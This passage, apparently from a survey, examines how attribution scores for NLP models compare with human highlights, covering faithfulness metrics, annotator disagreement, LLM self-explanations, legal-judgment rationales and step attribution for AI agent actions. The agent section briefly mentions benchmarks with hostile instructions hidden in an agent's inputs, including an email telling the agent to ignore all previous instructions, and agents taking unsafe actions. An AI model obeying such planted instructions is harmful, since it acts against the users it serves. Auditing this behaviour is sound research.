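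The couch example is harder to classify. "Sits" and "laying" make the two sentences contradictory. The model did not predict a contradiction from those words alone, but removing them changed its output almost completely, so they were necessary for the prediction and not sufficient. Carton and colleagues blame the metric because the model had failed to learn a rule that it should have learned. If the aim is to describe this model, however, the metric seems to have worked. The annotator correctly identified why the sentences contradict each other, but the highlight is an incomplete account of the model.

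The harmless comment does expose a fault in the metric. The model predicts "no attack" when it receives no text at all, so a blank highlight looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring everything against the output on an empty input. If *H* is the highlight, and *v* and *N* have the same meanings as before, the corrected grades are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{v(H) - v(\varnothing)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus H)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)},$$

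with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. Suppose the output is 0.95 on the full text, 0.85 on an empty one, 0.90 on the highlight alone and 0.87 on the text without the highlight. The uncorrected sufficiency is 0.95, but the corrected figure is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.08 to 0.8. A blank highlight always gets a corrected sufficiency of 0.

For RoBERTa, this correction removed most of the apparent sufficiency of highlights for harmless comments. It also showed that the model's bias towards one answer caused a large difference in FEVER, where highlights had been more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones. The correction is imperfect because it relies on the model's output for an empty text, which is a strange input. When the outputs on the full and empty texts are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so small changes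 in either output can change the grade a lot.

Carton and colleagues also tested whether RoBERTa could give the *correct* answer from the highlights alone. In four of the six datasets, a model given only the highlighted words at test time was more accurate than one given the full text, in some cases after retraining on highlights. They found this encouraging for training models with human explanations. But annotators often know the correct label when they choose which words to highlight, so the highlights can reveal it. In e-SNLI, highlights that appear only in the second sentence suggest that the label is neutral, whatever the words mean. A model that learned this pattern from the training highlights would become more accurate without getting better at comparing sentences.

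In their last test, they removed a growing random share of words from the highlights and measured how quickly each grade fell. With the spam filter, for example, someone might highlight both "winner" and "prize", and the test might then remove "prize" from the highlight.

| Rule | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| OR | stays at 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| AND | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 1 |

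For highlights in the three single-text datasets, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell relatively fast. This is the OR pattern, and it suggests redundancy. Highlights in e-SNLI and MultiRC were closer to the AND pattern, as expected when the answer depends on combining several pieces of text.

The grades also kept changing during training, even after RoBERTa's accuracy had stabilised. The highlights were the same throughout, so the model's dependence on those words must have changed.

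### How far annotators differ

Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators on film reviews. The most thorough one marked an average of 11.4 passages per review and the least thorough marked 5.0. Of the passages the least thorough annotator marked, 80% overlapped with the most thorough annotator's, but only 40% of the most thorough annotator's passages overlapped with the least thorough's. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much to mark. Annotators also sometimes disagreed about what the text showed. One cited "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same passage as evidence that the review was negative.

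DeYoung and colleagues report higher agreement, with average Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 across six datasets, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For three of the datasets, however, they compared each annotator with the majority vote. Since the annotator's own vote helps decide the majority, this overstates how well two independent people would agree.

Researchers then have to combine the annotators' highlights. Kamp and colleagues prepared two versions of a hate speech dataset, one with every word that any annotator marked and one with only the words that all of them marked. The same attribution scores could agree well with one version and badly with the other. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that several highlights are often equally valid. If so, a dataset that includes only one of them will penalise a method for finding another.

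Models vary too. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, asked 42 native French speakers to classify ten newspaper excerpts as news or opinion and colour the words that had led to their own choice. The researchers also trained 100 copies of a French language model on the same articles, changing only the random seed, and scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a model's output back through its layers to the input.

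To measure consistency, Bogaert and colleagues correlated each explanation with the average of all the others. Human explanations agreed more than model explanations on the single most important word, but less when all words were included. People were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces, while the models were more consistent on news, with average correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 on opinion.

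People and models often gave weight to different parts of the text. In one news excerpt, people favoured sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "comments". In one opinion piece, people marked loaded verbs such as "mock" and "worry", while the models gave more weight to connectives such as "however" and "because". All 42 people classified another excerpt as opinion, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news.

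These results may understate how much people differ, because the ten short texts were chosen after an initial group of 26 readers had agreed on how to classify them. The study also assumes that LRP is reasonably faithful, so some of the variation between models could come from errors in the scores. Even so, the results point to a general problem with using one highlight to check the scores of every model. If two models give the same answer by relying on different words, a highlight that correctly marks the words one model used must be wrong or incomplete for the other.

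Bogaert and colleagues also sorted the LRP scores into the colours that people had used, assigning each colour to the same number of words as people had. This made the models' explanations look more human, although the models and their outputs had not changed.

### When agreement ranks the wrong method first

Suppose people mark the same kind of cue in each of 100 cases. A model relies on that cue in 90 cases and on a shortcut, such as a source's name, in the other 10. One attribution method always points to the cue people marked. A second is perfectly faithful, so it always points to the cue the model used. A third is noisy. It points to the cue the model used in 72 of the 90 cases and 8 of the 10, and to an irrelevant word in the rest.

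| Method | Agrees with people | Right about the model | Shortcut cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the human cue | 100 | 90 | 0 of 10 |
| Perfectly faithful | 90 | 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Noisy | 72 | 80 | 8 of 10 |

Ranking the methods by their agreement with people puts the first method above the faithful one, although the first method never detects the shortcut. It correctly puts the noisy method last. Agreement can therefore reveal errors that fall on irrelevant words, but it gives high scores to errors that fall on the words people expect.

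More generally, if the model relies on the cue people highlighted in a share *q* of cases and a method points to that cue in a larger share *g*, the method is wrong about the model in at least *g* − *q* of cases. Increasing agreement beyond *q* raises this minimum. We can't determine *q* from the highlights, because it depends on the model.

### Should agreement with people count?

Agreement with human judgement, or plausibility, is nevertheless a popular criterion. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most used of the review's 12 criteria.

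One argument for comparing explanations with human highlights is that an explanation doesn't help people who can't make sense of it, and people judge explanations against what they already know. Jacovi and Goldberg describe several uses that depend on this comparison. Someone disputing a decision can point to a word that the model wrongly ignored. A developer can separate cases where the model relied on the wrong words from cases where it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. A user who doesn't know the answer can become suspicious if the explanation consists of punctuation.

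Jin and colleagues reply that explanations can become clearer without becoming more plausible. In one of their examples, a model identifies a bee from the flower next to it. A heatmap over the flower may puzzle a user. Adding the caption "flower" makes the model's reason clear, but a nearby flower is still a bad reason for calling something a bee.

Another concern is that plausible explanations persuade people whether or not the model is right. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours with an AI system's help, the doctors rated the explanations 6.5 out of 10 on average when their final decision matched the system's, and 3.8 when it didn't. Matching decisions are only a rough sign of persuasion, since a doctor may have reached the same answer independently. But an analysis that adjusted for the difficulty of each scan still found that plausible explanations increased agreement.

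This is a problem if plausibility is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose doctors accept a share *r* of the system's suggestions, regardless of whether they are correct, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If the system's accuracy is *A* and the doctors' is *D*, their combined accuracy in the simplest case is

$$rA + (1-r)D.$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of *A* and *D*. With accuracies of 90% and 80% and half the suggestions accepted, the result is 85%, which is worse than leaving every decision to the system. Explanations can make the team more accurate than either the doctors or the system alone only if they help doctors reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones. When Jin and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on brain scans, the methods whose explanations were more plausible on average also gave more plausible explanations of wrong predictions.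 The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg object that plausibility helps to persuade people, which is at most a goal of whoever provides the explanation. The person asking for it wants to understand the decision. They imagine a system for film reviews in which a selector picks out words and a predictor judges the sentiment from those words alone. The developers have trained the selector to imitate human highlights. Given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", the selector classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran". Since people would not cite that word, it passes on "disappointed" instead, and the predictor labels the review negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The explanation is plausible and accurately shows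 what the predictor received, but it hides the prejudice that decided the outcome.

One could use agreement with human highlights only to choose between equally faithful explanations. This is reasonable when the choice is between two occurrences of "great". It is riskier when a cue people would highlight and a shortcut are each sufficient for the output. An explanation that names only the human cue would then be accurate but incomplete, because readers wouldn't learn that the shortcut is also sufficient.

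A better reason to compare attributions with human highlights is that the comparison can show when a model relied on the wrong reasons. Jin and colleagues accept this use, provided that the explanations are faithful. They propose measuring how well plausibility predicts something that users want to know, such as whether the model's answer is correct. In their earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and correctness was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods, so an implausible explanation was a fairly weak sign of an error.

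But this argument supports using human judgement to assess the *model*, once the attribution method has been shown by other means to be faithful. It doesn't support choosing the method by its agreement with people. In the 100-case example, the faithful method disagrees with people in exactly the 10 cases where the model used the shortcut. A developer looking for wrong reasons needs to see those disagreements, and choosing by agreement would favour the method that never shows them.

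## How far scores match human highlights

Importance scores can disagree with a human highlight for three main reasons. The attribution method may be wrong about the model, the model may have relied on evidence that people didn't mark, or the highlight may leave out words that would have served equally well. A single grade isn't enough to tell which reason applies, but comparing grades sometimes helps. If two methods score the same model on the same texts, for instance, neither the model nor the highlights can explain the difference between their grades.

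Since random scores do better when highlights are longer, comparing experiments requires a correction for chance:

$$\text{corrected grade} = \frac{\text{grade} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}},$$

which gives 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect match.

### Three tasks and three kinds of network

Atanasova and colleagues compared scores with highlights on e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the long film reviews, and tweets that express a positive, negative or neutral feeling. They trained five copies each of BERT, an LSTM and a CNN, which is a simpler network that detects short patterns of words. These are the average precisions for BERT.

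| Scores | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Gradient times input, mean, on an untrained BERT | 0.280 | 0.083 | 0.558 |
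| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

Uncorrected grades are highest for tweets, but people marked about half the words in each tweet, so random scores reach 0.573. After the correction for chance, the top method gets 0.47 on both tweets and e-SNLI, and only 0.12 on film reviews.

Incomplete highlights probably explain part of the low figure for film reviews. The annotators were told not to mark everything, and the average highlight covers 56 words out of 835. Some of the words counted as errors must therefore be good evidence, although the experiment can't show how many.

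The gap between the norm and the mean of gradient times input is easier to explain, because the model and the highlights are the same in both rows. The mean version ranks words exactly as the standard method does, since it only divides every word's total by the same number. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between words. Positive and negative values cancel in a mean, whereas a norm counts them all as positive. The mean version also did no better than random scores when the same researchers masked words in order of importance and measured how BERT's performance on e-SNLI fell. Two different tests suggest that the mean version itself is at fault.

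Averaging doesn't always reduce agreement with human highlights by much. For the plain gradient on e-SNLI, the mean scored 0.614 and the norm 0.615. That would make sense if the software took absolute values before averaging, as some packages do by default, because positive and negative values would then not cancel.

Computing attribution scores for the correct label instead of the predicted one matters little for BERT on e-SNLI, where its F1 was 0.89, because the two labels are usually the same. The LSTM's F1 on film reviews was only 0.57, not much better than guessing, so many of its attribution scores are for a label it didn't predict.

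### Agreement without learning

Atanasova and colleagues also computed scores for untrained networks with random weights. For BERT, these scores' agreement with human highlights was close to chance or below it. The LSTM's results were more troubling. On e-SNLI, the norm of its plain gradient had an average precision of 0.410 before training and 0.502 after, compared with 0.297 for random scores, so more than half of its advantage over chance was present before training. On film reviews, training barely changed the average precision, from 0.106 to 0.108.

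An untrained network can't be relying on the evidence that people marked, so the agreement must come from something else the scores and highlights share, possibly word position. An LSTM processes a text in order, and the last words may have the largest gradients because it processed them most recently. In e-SNLI the second sentence comes last, and it contains the whole highlight whenever the label is neutral. Whatever the cause, beating random scores is a weak result for a method unless it also does clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained one.

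### Agreement and faithfulness in the same experiment

Atanasova and colleagues masked the words in steps of 10%, plotted the model's performance as a deletion curve, and summarised the curve by the area under it. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner, so the attribution scores count as more faithful.

They concluded that agreement and faithfulness are separate properties, because the models with the highest faithfulness didn't always have the highest agreement. On e-SNLI, for example, the CNN had the best faithfulness for seven of the nine methods, but BERT's scores matched the human highlights better.

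That comparison is between models. When methods are compared on a single model, the more faithful ones sometimes also agree better with people. For BERT on e-SNLI, the four most faithful methods were also the four with the best agreement. On film reviews, the norm of gradient times input had more than twice the agreement of random scores, but its area in the masking test was 50.2, compared with 49.3 for random masking, and the results varied by about 9 points between copies of the model. The masking test therefore gave no evidence that this method described the model, despite its agreement with people.

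Leave-one-out did even worse on film reviews, with agreement barely above chance and an area of 69.0. Redundancy is a likely cause, since few single words can matter much in a review of more than 800 words.

Attribution scores for a more accurate model don't always match human highlights better. On e-SNLI, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the CNN (F1 of 0.79 compared with 0.77), but its best agreement was lower (0.51 compared with 0.60). On tweets, BERT was the most accurate of the three models, but the CNN had the highest agreement, at 0.816.

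### Scoring phrases instead of words

People tend to mark phrases, and on tasks with two texts they often have in mind a relation between words, such as the conflict between "sits" and "laying". Most attribution methods score one word at a time. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested whether this difference explains some of the disagreement in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They used BERT and a similar model, BART, on FEVER's claims and on SNLI, which supplies the sentence pairs in e-SNLI.

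Besides single words, they scored pairs of words, one from each text. They then used a clustering algorithm to group strongly linked pairs into pairs of phrases, and gave each phrase pair the average score of its word pairs. The table shows average precision, in percent, for the words in the selected explanations. Each format has its own random baseline.

| Model and data | Words: Shapley | Words: integrated gradients | Words: random | Phrases: Shapley | Phrases: integrated gradients | Phrases: random |
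|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 75.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| BERT, FEVER | 58.1 | 61.1 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| BART, SNLI | 65.7 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | 59.4 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

Single-word scores did worse than random words in all eight comparisons. For BERT, they reached 75.5%, which could look respectable without the 76.3% for random words. Attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to combine information from different words, did slightly better than chance on SNLI but no better on FEVER.

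These figures can't be compared with those of Atanasova and colleagues, who found that Shapley values scored well above chance on similar sentence pairs. Sun and colleagues cut off each ranking at the number of words in the top phrases, so that all formats would have the same length. Their chance level for BERT is 76%, compared with 30% in the earlier study.

Scores for phrases matched human highlights better than scores for single words did, and Sun and colleagues conclude that phrases are more plausible because they are more coherent. But on FEVER, much of the gain also appears in the random baseline. For BART, that baseline rose from 60.9% with single words to 69.5% with phrases, about the same increase as for the Shapley scores. The clearest improvement beyond chance was for BART on SNLI, where phrases beat their random baseline by 10 to 13 points.

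The models were the same throughout, so changing the format can't have made them use more human-like evidence. Phrases also scored worse on comprehensiveness than single words or word pairs, probably because they include neighbouring words that contribute nothing to the prediction. People highlight such words too, because it is easier to mark "not a very good film" whole than in pieces. Part of the agreement between phrases and highlights is therefore about where phrases begin and end.

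### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A large language model can also highlight the words that mattered when someone asks it to. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared such *self-explanations* with attribution scores for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and about 100 short biographies, from which a model must identify the person's medical occupation. They also collected self-explanations from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but not attribution scores, which require access to a model's internals.

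Each attribution method selected exactly as many words as the person had marked. Precision, recall and F1 are then all equal to the share of selected words that appear in the highlight, which we can call *F*. The chance level is simply *p*, the share of the text that the person marked. The two selections treat a share 1 − 2*p*(1 − *F*) of all words alike, and by chance they would treat 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) alike. Cohen's kappa is therefore

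$$\kappa = \frac{2p(1-p) - 2p(1-F)}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{F - p}{1 - p},$$

which is the corrected grade from the start of this section. Applied to average figures it is only approximate, because *p* varies from text to text.

After fine-tuning on each task, the best attribution method for each model had a corrected grade of 0.27 to 0.32 on e-SNLI, 0.17 to 0.32 on the biographies and less than 0.1 on FEVER. By the same calculation, GPT-4 Turbo's self-explanations reached 0.35, 0.50 and 0.14.

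Fine-tuning makes the experiment more informative because it changes the model but not the highlights or the attribution method. The next table gives F1 on e-SNLI, where randomly chosen words score 26.5%.

| Model | Plain gradient, before | Plain gradient, after | Self-explanation, before | Self-explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.5 | 49.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9 | 46.6 | 45.7 | 44.3 |
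| Llama-3-8B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 43.1 | 30.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the models gave the right answer for only 31% to 38% of the pairs, about as often as if they had guessed among the three labels. Over ten rounds of training, the agreement of gradient times input with the human highlights rose almost in step with accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. Incomplete highlights can't explain the rise, because the highlights stayed the same. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that training directs the models towards the right words. That is plausible, but some of the rise may come from computing the scores for the correct label, which the models usually didn't choose before training and usually did afterwards.

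Llama-3's self-explanations moved the other way, resembling human highlights less as its accuracy improved (a correlation of −0.90) and ending close to chance. Training on the classification task may have damaged the model's ability to follow the separate instruction to explain itself. On the biographies, however, its self-explanations scored about 60% both before and after training, well above any attribution method.

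### Do the highlighted words matter more to the model?

Fayyaz and colleagues then masked the selected words and counted how often the predicted label changed. They did the same with the human highlights, which directly tests whether the highlighted words influenced the model's prediction. In this test, the scores and self-explanations were for the predicted label. The table shows the percentage of labels that masking changed after the models were fine-tuned on e-SNLI.

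| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlight | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Plain gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Self-explanation | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and model, masking the words people highlighted changed more labels than masking the words chosen by the best attribution method. One combination was a tie, and in the other, Mistral on the biographies, masking the words chosen by gradient scores changed slightly more labels. Most of the differences are small. In the e-SNLI test set, for example, the gap between 51% and 46% is 15 pairs out of 300.

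These results make it less likely that scores and highlights disagreed because the models ignored the words people marked. If the models had ignored those words, masking them should have changed few labels. On FEVER, where scores and highlights barely agreed, masking the words people highlighted changed 18.7% of Mistral's labels. Masking the words picked by the plain gradient changed 12.3%, and masking the entire text changed only 23.0%. By this test, people identified the words that affected Mistral's labels better than the scores did.

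These results call for caution, partly because human highlights are often unbroken phrases. Removing a whole phrase may do more damage than removing the same number of scattered words, as Song and colleagues found with clumps of pixels. A changed label is also weak evidence that a selection is complete. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes five children chasing a ball and the second describes ten children playing. A person marked "Five" and "ten". The contradiction depends on both numbers, so a method that selects "ten" and an irrelevant word can change the label as reliably as one that selects both numbers. This may explain how Mistral's plain gradient equalled the human result on e-SNLI while sharing only about half its words with the highlights.

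Self-explanations from two of the three models did worse than random words, possibly in part because they masked fewer words than the other selections. Language models don't always return as many words as requested, and sometimes return words that aren't in the text.

The test did not work before fine-tuning. Masking *every* word of an e-SNLI pair changed none of Mistral's or Llama-2's labels, because these models gave almost the same answer to everything, so no explanation could do well. Earlier experiments often dealt with poor accuracy by leaving out the texts that a model got wrong, which could be more than half of them. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that low accuracy may explain why other researchers found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

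### Tokens that people never mark

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used harder texts. Along with short film-review snippets, they tested models on news articles that may contain signs of forced labour, and on claims about climate change with evidence from Wikipedia. The models were Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They compared self-explanations with human highlights only when the model had answered correctly, which avoids mixing explanations of different labels.

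| Text | Kappa between self-explanations and people |
|---|---|
| English film-review snippets | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was higher where a few obvious words indicate the answer, as "hours" and "day" do in articles about overtime. But the highlights for abuse of vulnerability consist largely of words such as "workers" and "children", which appear throughout these articles.

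Ambiguity in the human highlights explains the low agreement on climate claims much better than the low agreement on forced labour. On the climate claims, the annotators' average kappa with each other was only 0.36, so Gemma's 0.24 isn't far below what another person would achieve. Reasonable people can differ over which evidence bears on a vague claim such as "The polar bear population has been growing", which gives no period or region. On the news articles about forced labour, two annotators who both worked on 100 articles had an overlap of 0.73 (shared words divided by all words that either one marked), which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84.

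For the snippets and news articles, Brandl and Eberle also computed attribution scores with gradient times input and LRP. They compared the kinds of words that the scores and the human highlights selected, but didn't measure kappa between the two. In the news articles, attribution scores tended to be high for the names of people and organisations, dates, web addresses, and publishers such as Reuters and CNN. Common function words made up 12% to 25% of the top-scoring tokens, compared with 34% to 39% of human highlights. Some of the highest scores went to the invisible token that marks the start of a text.

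That marker isn't part of the article, so no person could have highlighted it. Brandl and Eberle point out that models need such tokens for their internal processing, so a high score may be accurate. A comparison with human highlights should therefore leave these tokens out and rank only the words that both people and the method could have chosen. "Reuters" may score highly because the model has learned a shortcut, that certain publishers report on forced labour, or just because the method gives high scores to rare names. One could test this by deleting only the publisher's name from many articles and checking whether the model's answers change.

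Brandl and Eberle judged the attribution scores less faithful than self-explanations, because masking their top tokens lowered the model's confidence in its answer less. But the comparison favoured self-explanations. A self-explanation is an unordered list of words, so they ordered each list by searching for the words whose masking lowered the model's confidence most, while LRP had to use its own ranking. The self-explanations were therefore ordered by the same measure used to grade them. When Brandl and Eberle masked the same words in random order, confidence fell much less. The result shows that self-explanations contain some words that matter a great deal to the model, but not that the model can identify which ones they are.

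### Passages for lawyers

Legal judgments are a demanding test of agreement because the texts are long and the reasons matter to the people affected. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Half of their 3,146 cases involved a violation, and the model reached an F1 of 0.77.

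They extracted passages from each case with two methods. MaRC learns which words to hide. It looks for a selection that preserves the prediction on its own and weakens it when removed, and it favours unbroken stretches of text. ISR takes word scores from seven sources, including LIME, integrated gradients, attention and random numbers, and for each case picks the source that does best when its selected text is masked. The two faithfulness metrics below are corrected for the model's output on an empty text, and higher is better for both.

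| | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

MaRC gets much better grades than the rest, but it searches for selections with these two qualities, so its grades partly measure how well the search worked. Neither MaRC nor ISR ranked first under a version of ROAR.

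One legal expert marked the passages that supported the court's finding in ten cases where it had found a violation of the right to a fair trial or the right to private and family life. A second expert then read only the passages from MaRC, ISR and the first expert, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven.

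The sample is small, with ten cases and one lawyer, but several experts had reached a similar verdict in an earlier round on five other cases. They judged the passages one at a time, and by majority vote only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the violation. The experts agreed fairly well on MaRC's passages, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and less well on ISR's, with 0.53.

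Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. Good reasons that the first expert overlooked can't explain this difference, because the second expert judged the extracted passages directly, not by their overlap with the first expert's. This is an advantage in law, where experts often mark different passages. *From Dissonance to Insights*, which collected highlights for cases from the same court, found only weak agreement between two specialists in human rights law and limited agreement between models and experts.

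The design can't separate the model's reasons from the way the methods cut up the text. ISR returned 25 fragments from a dispute over a flat in Moscow, such as "sold the" and "gift . b . annulment". The expert called them "random words". ISR selects runs of at least five tokens without regard to sentence boundaries, so a fragment may miss the fact that mattered and include only the words next to it. The first expert chose whole paragraphs or long continuous passages. These fragments might have failed even if LEGAL-BERT had relied on the same facts as the lawyers.

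Some fragments that seem meaningless could also be evidence. The expert complained of irrelevant dates, but the right to a fair trial includes a hearing within a reasonable time, and a series of dates shows how long the proceedings took. A classifier might well have learned to use them, but a lawyer who sees only "on 15" and "on 12" can't tell whether it did.

Language models aren't yet a substitute for the expert. Namazov and colleagues asked three open models to make the same judgements on all 30 sets of passages. On sufficiency, Llama-3.1-70B agreed best with the second expert when given no examples, with a kappa of 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma-2-27B's kappa was −0.03.

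A more direct check would be to give LEGAL-BERT only the first expert's passages, as Fayyaz and colleagues did with highlights, and then the case without them. If the prediction stayed about the same on the passages alone but changed greatly without them, the model would be using much the same facts as the lawyer, and the unreadable fragments would come from the extraction methods. If removing the passages barely changed the prediction, the result would be harder to interpret, since the rest of the case might repeat the same facts.

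## Reviewers' labels for the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools, reading the results and exchanging messages with a user. When it cancels a booking or sends money, a reviewer may want to know which earlier step led to that action. Here the features are the earlier steps, and each gets a score for its importance to the action. A person (or another model) names the step that the action depended on, instead of highlighting part of an input.

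### One action, two right answers

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's customer service agent that cancels a reservation. The history opens with the airline's policy, which includes a rule that the agent must list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before making it. In step 4 the customer gives the reservation number, 3RK2T9. In step 7 the agent asks whether to cancel 3RK2T9, in step 8 the customer says yes, and in step 9 the agent cancels it.

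The correct label for an action depends on what the reviewer asks about it. For the cancellation, a reviewer could ask which policy requirement governed it, which was the rule about confirmation, or where the reservation number came from, which was the customer's message in step 4. A benchmark with a single "most important step" for each action would have to count one of these correct answers as an error. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving the attribution method a question about the action, along with the history and the action itself.

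### Scoring a history step by step

Earlier methods had no such question. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score steps by replaying the history. They show the model the first step, then the first two, and so on, and each time compute the probability of the action *a* that the agent eventually took. The score of step *i* is the gain when that step appears:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i) - \log p(a \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i-1).$$

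Credit for an agent's action depends heavily on the order of its steps. If the spam filter's two cues arrived one after the other, the first would get all the credit under an OR rule and the second would get all of it under an AND rule. The Shapley value averages over both orders, but an agent's steps happen in only one order.

Within the highest-scoring steps, Qian and colleagues then score each sentence *s* by adding two quantities. One is the fall in the action's log-probability when they remove the sentence, and the other is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus that given the full history up to that step. Writing *C* for that history, the sum is

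$$\big[\log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)\big] + \big[\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)\big] = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

The full history cancels, so the score simply compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

In one case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step is an earlier message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop had helped to earn $800. This explanation is believable. The scores come from Llama-3.1-70B, the same model that made the recommendation.

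To test their method against human judgement, Qian and colleagues had five annotators read only eight histories and mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to the action. They kept only the sentences that all five had marked. Their method's top sentence was among these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those percentages fit 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference may be only two passages. Keeping only unanimous choices also favours obvious evidence, such as an email that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions. The researchers used the marks to grade sentences only within steps that the method had already selected, so the figures don't show whether it selected the right steps.

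In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested step scores on a much larger set of 1,351 histories, each labelled with one main cause. Language models helped produce the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some histories may have other plausible explanations. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled step first. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows the result of always choosing the step just before the action.

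| Agent's action | Gain as steps appear | Leave-one-out | Always the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| Did something unsafe | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Refused | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

Overall, the step-by-step gain did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the content of the history. Leave-one-out beat that rule for every kind of action, but its accuracy depended heavily on how far the labelled step was from the action. For unsafe actions, it found the labelled step 85% of the time when that step came just before the action, and 37% of the time when the step came earlier.

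One likely reason is that later steps often repeat what earlier ones established, as steps 7 and 8 repeat the reservation number in the airline example. Leave-one-out removes a step but keeps everything that followed from it, so it measures only the step's direct effect. A label that names the origin of an action concerns a different effect, so a low grade here doesn't necessarily mean that the score is wrong about the model.

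The position of the labelled step can also inflate a method's agreement with reviewers' labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time in existing collections of agent failures. The same rule did little better than chance on the failures where rerunning the agent could confirm the decisive step.

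### A benchmark of auditors' questions

Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,396 questions about an AI agent's actions in simulated customer service and in tests where hostile instructions are hidden in the material the agent reads. GPT-4.1 was the agent for 1,141 of the questions and Qwen3.5-9B for the other 255. The questions are about which policy governed an action, where a value in the action came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what led to an unsafe action. Half of the histories for GPT-4.1 have at least 23 steps.

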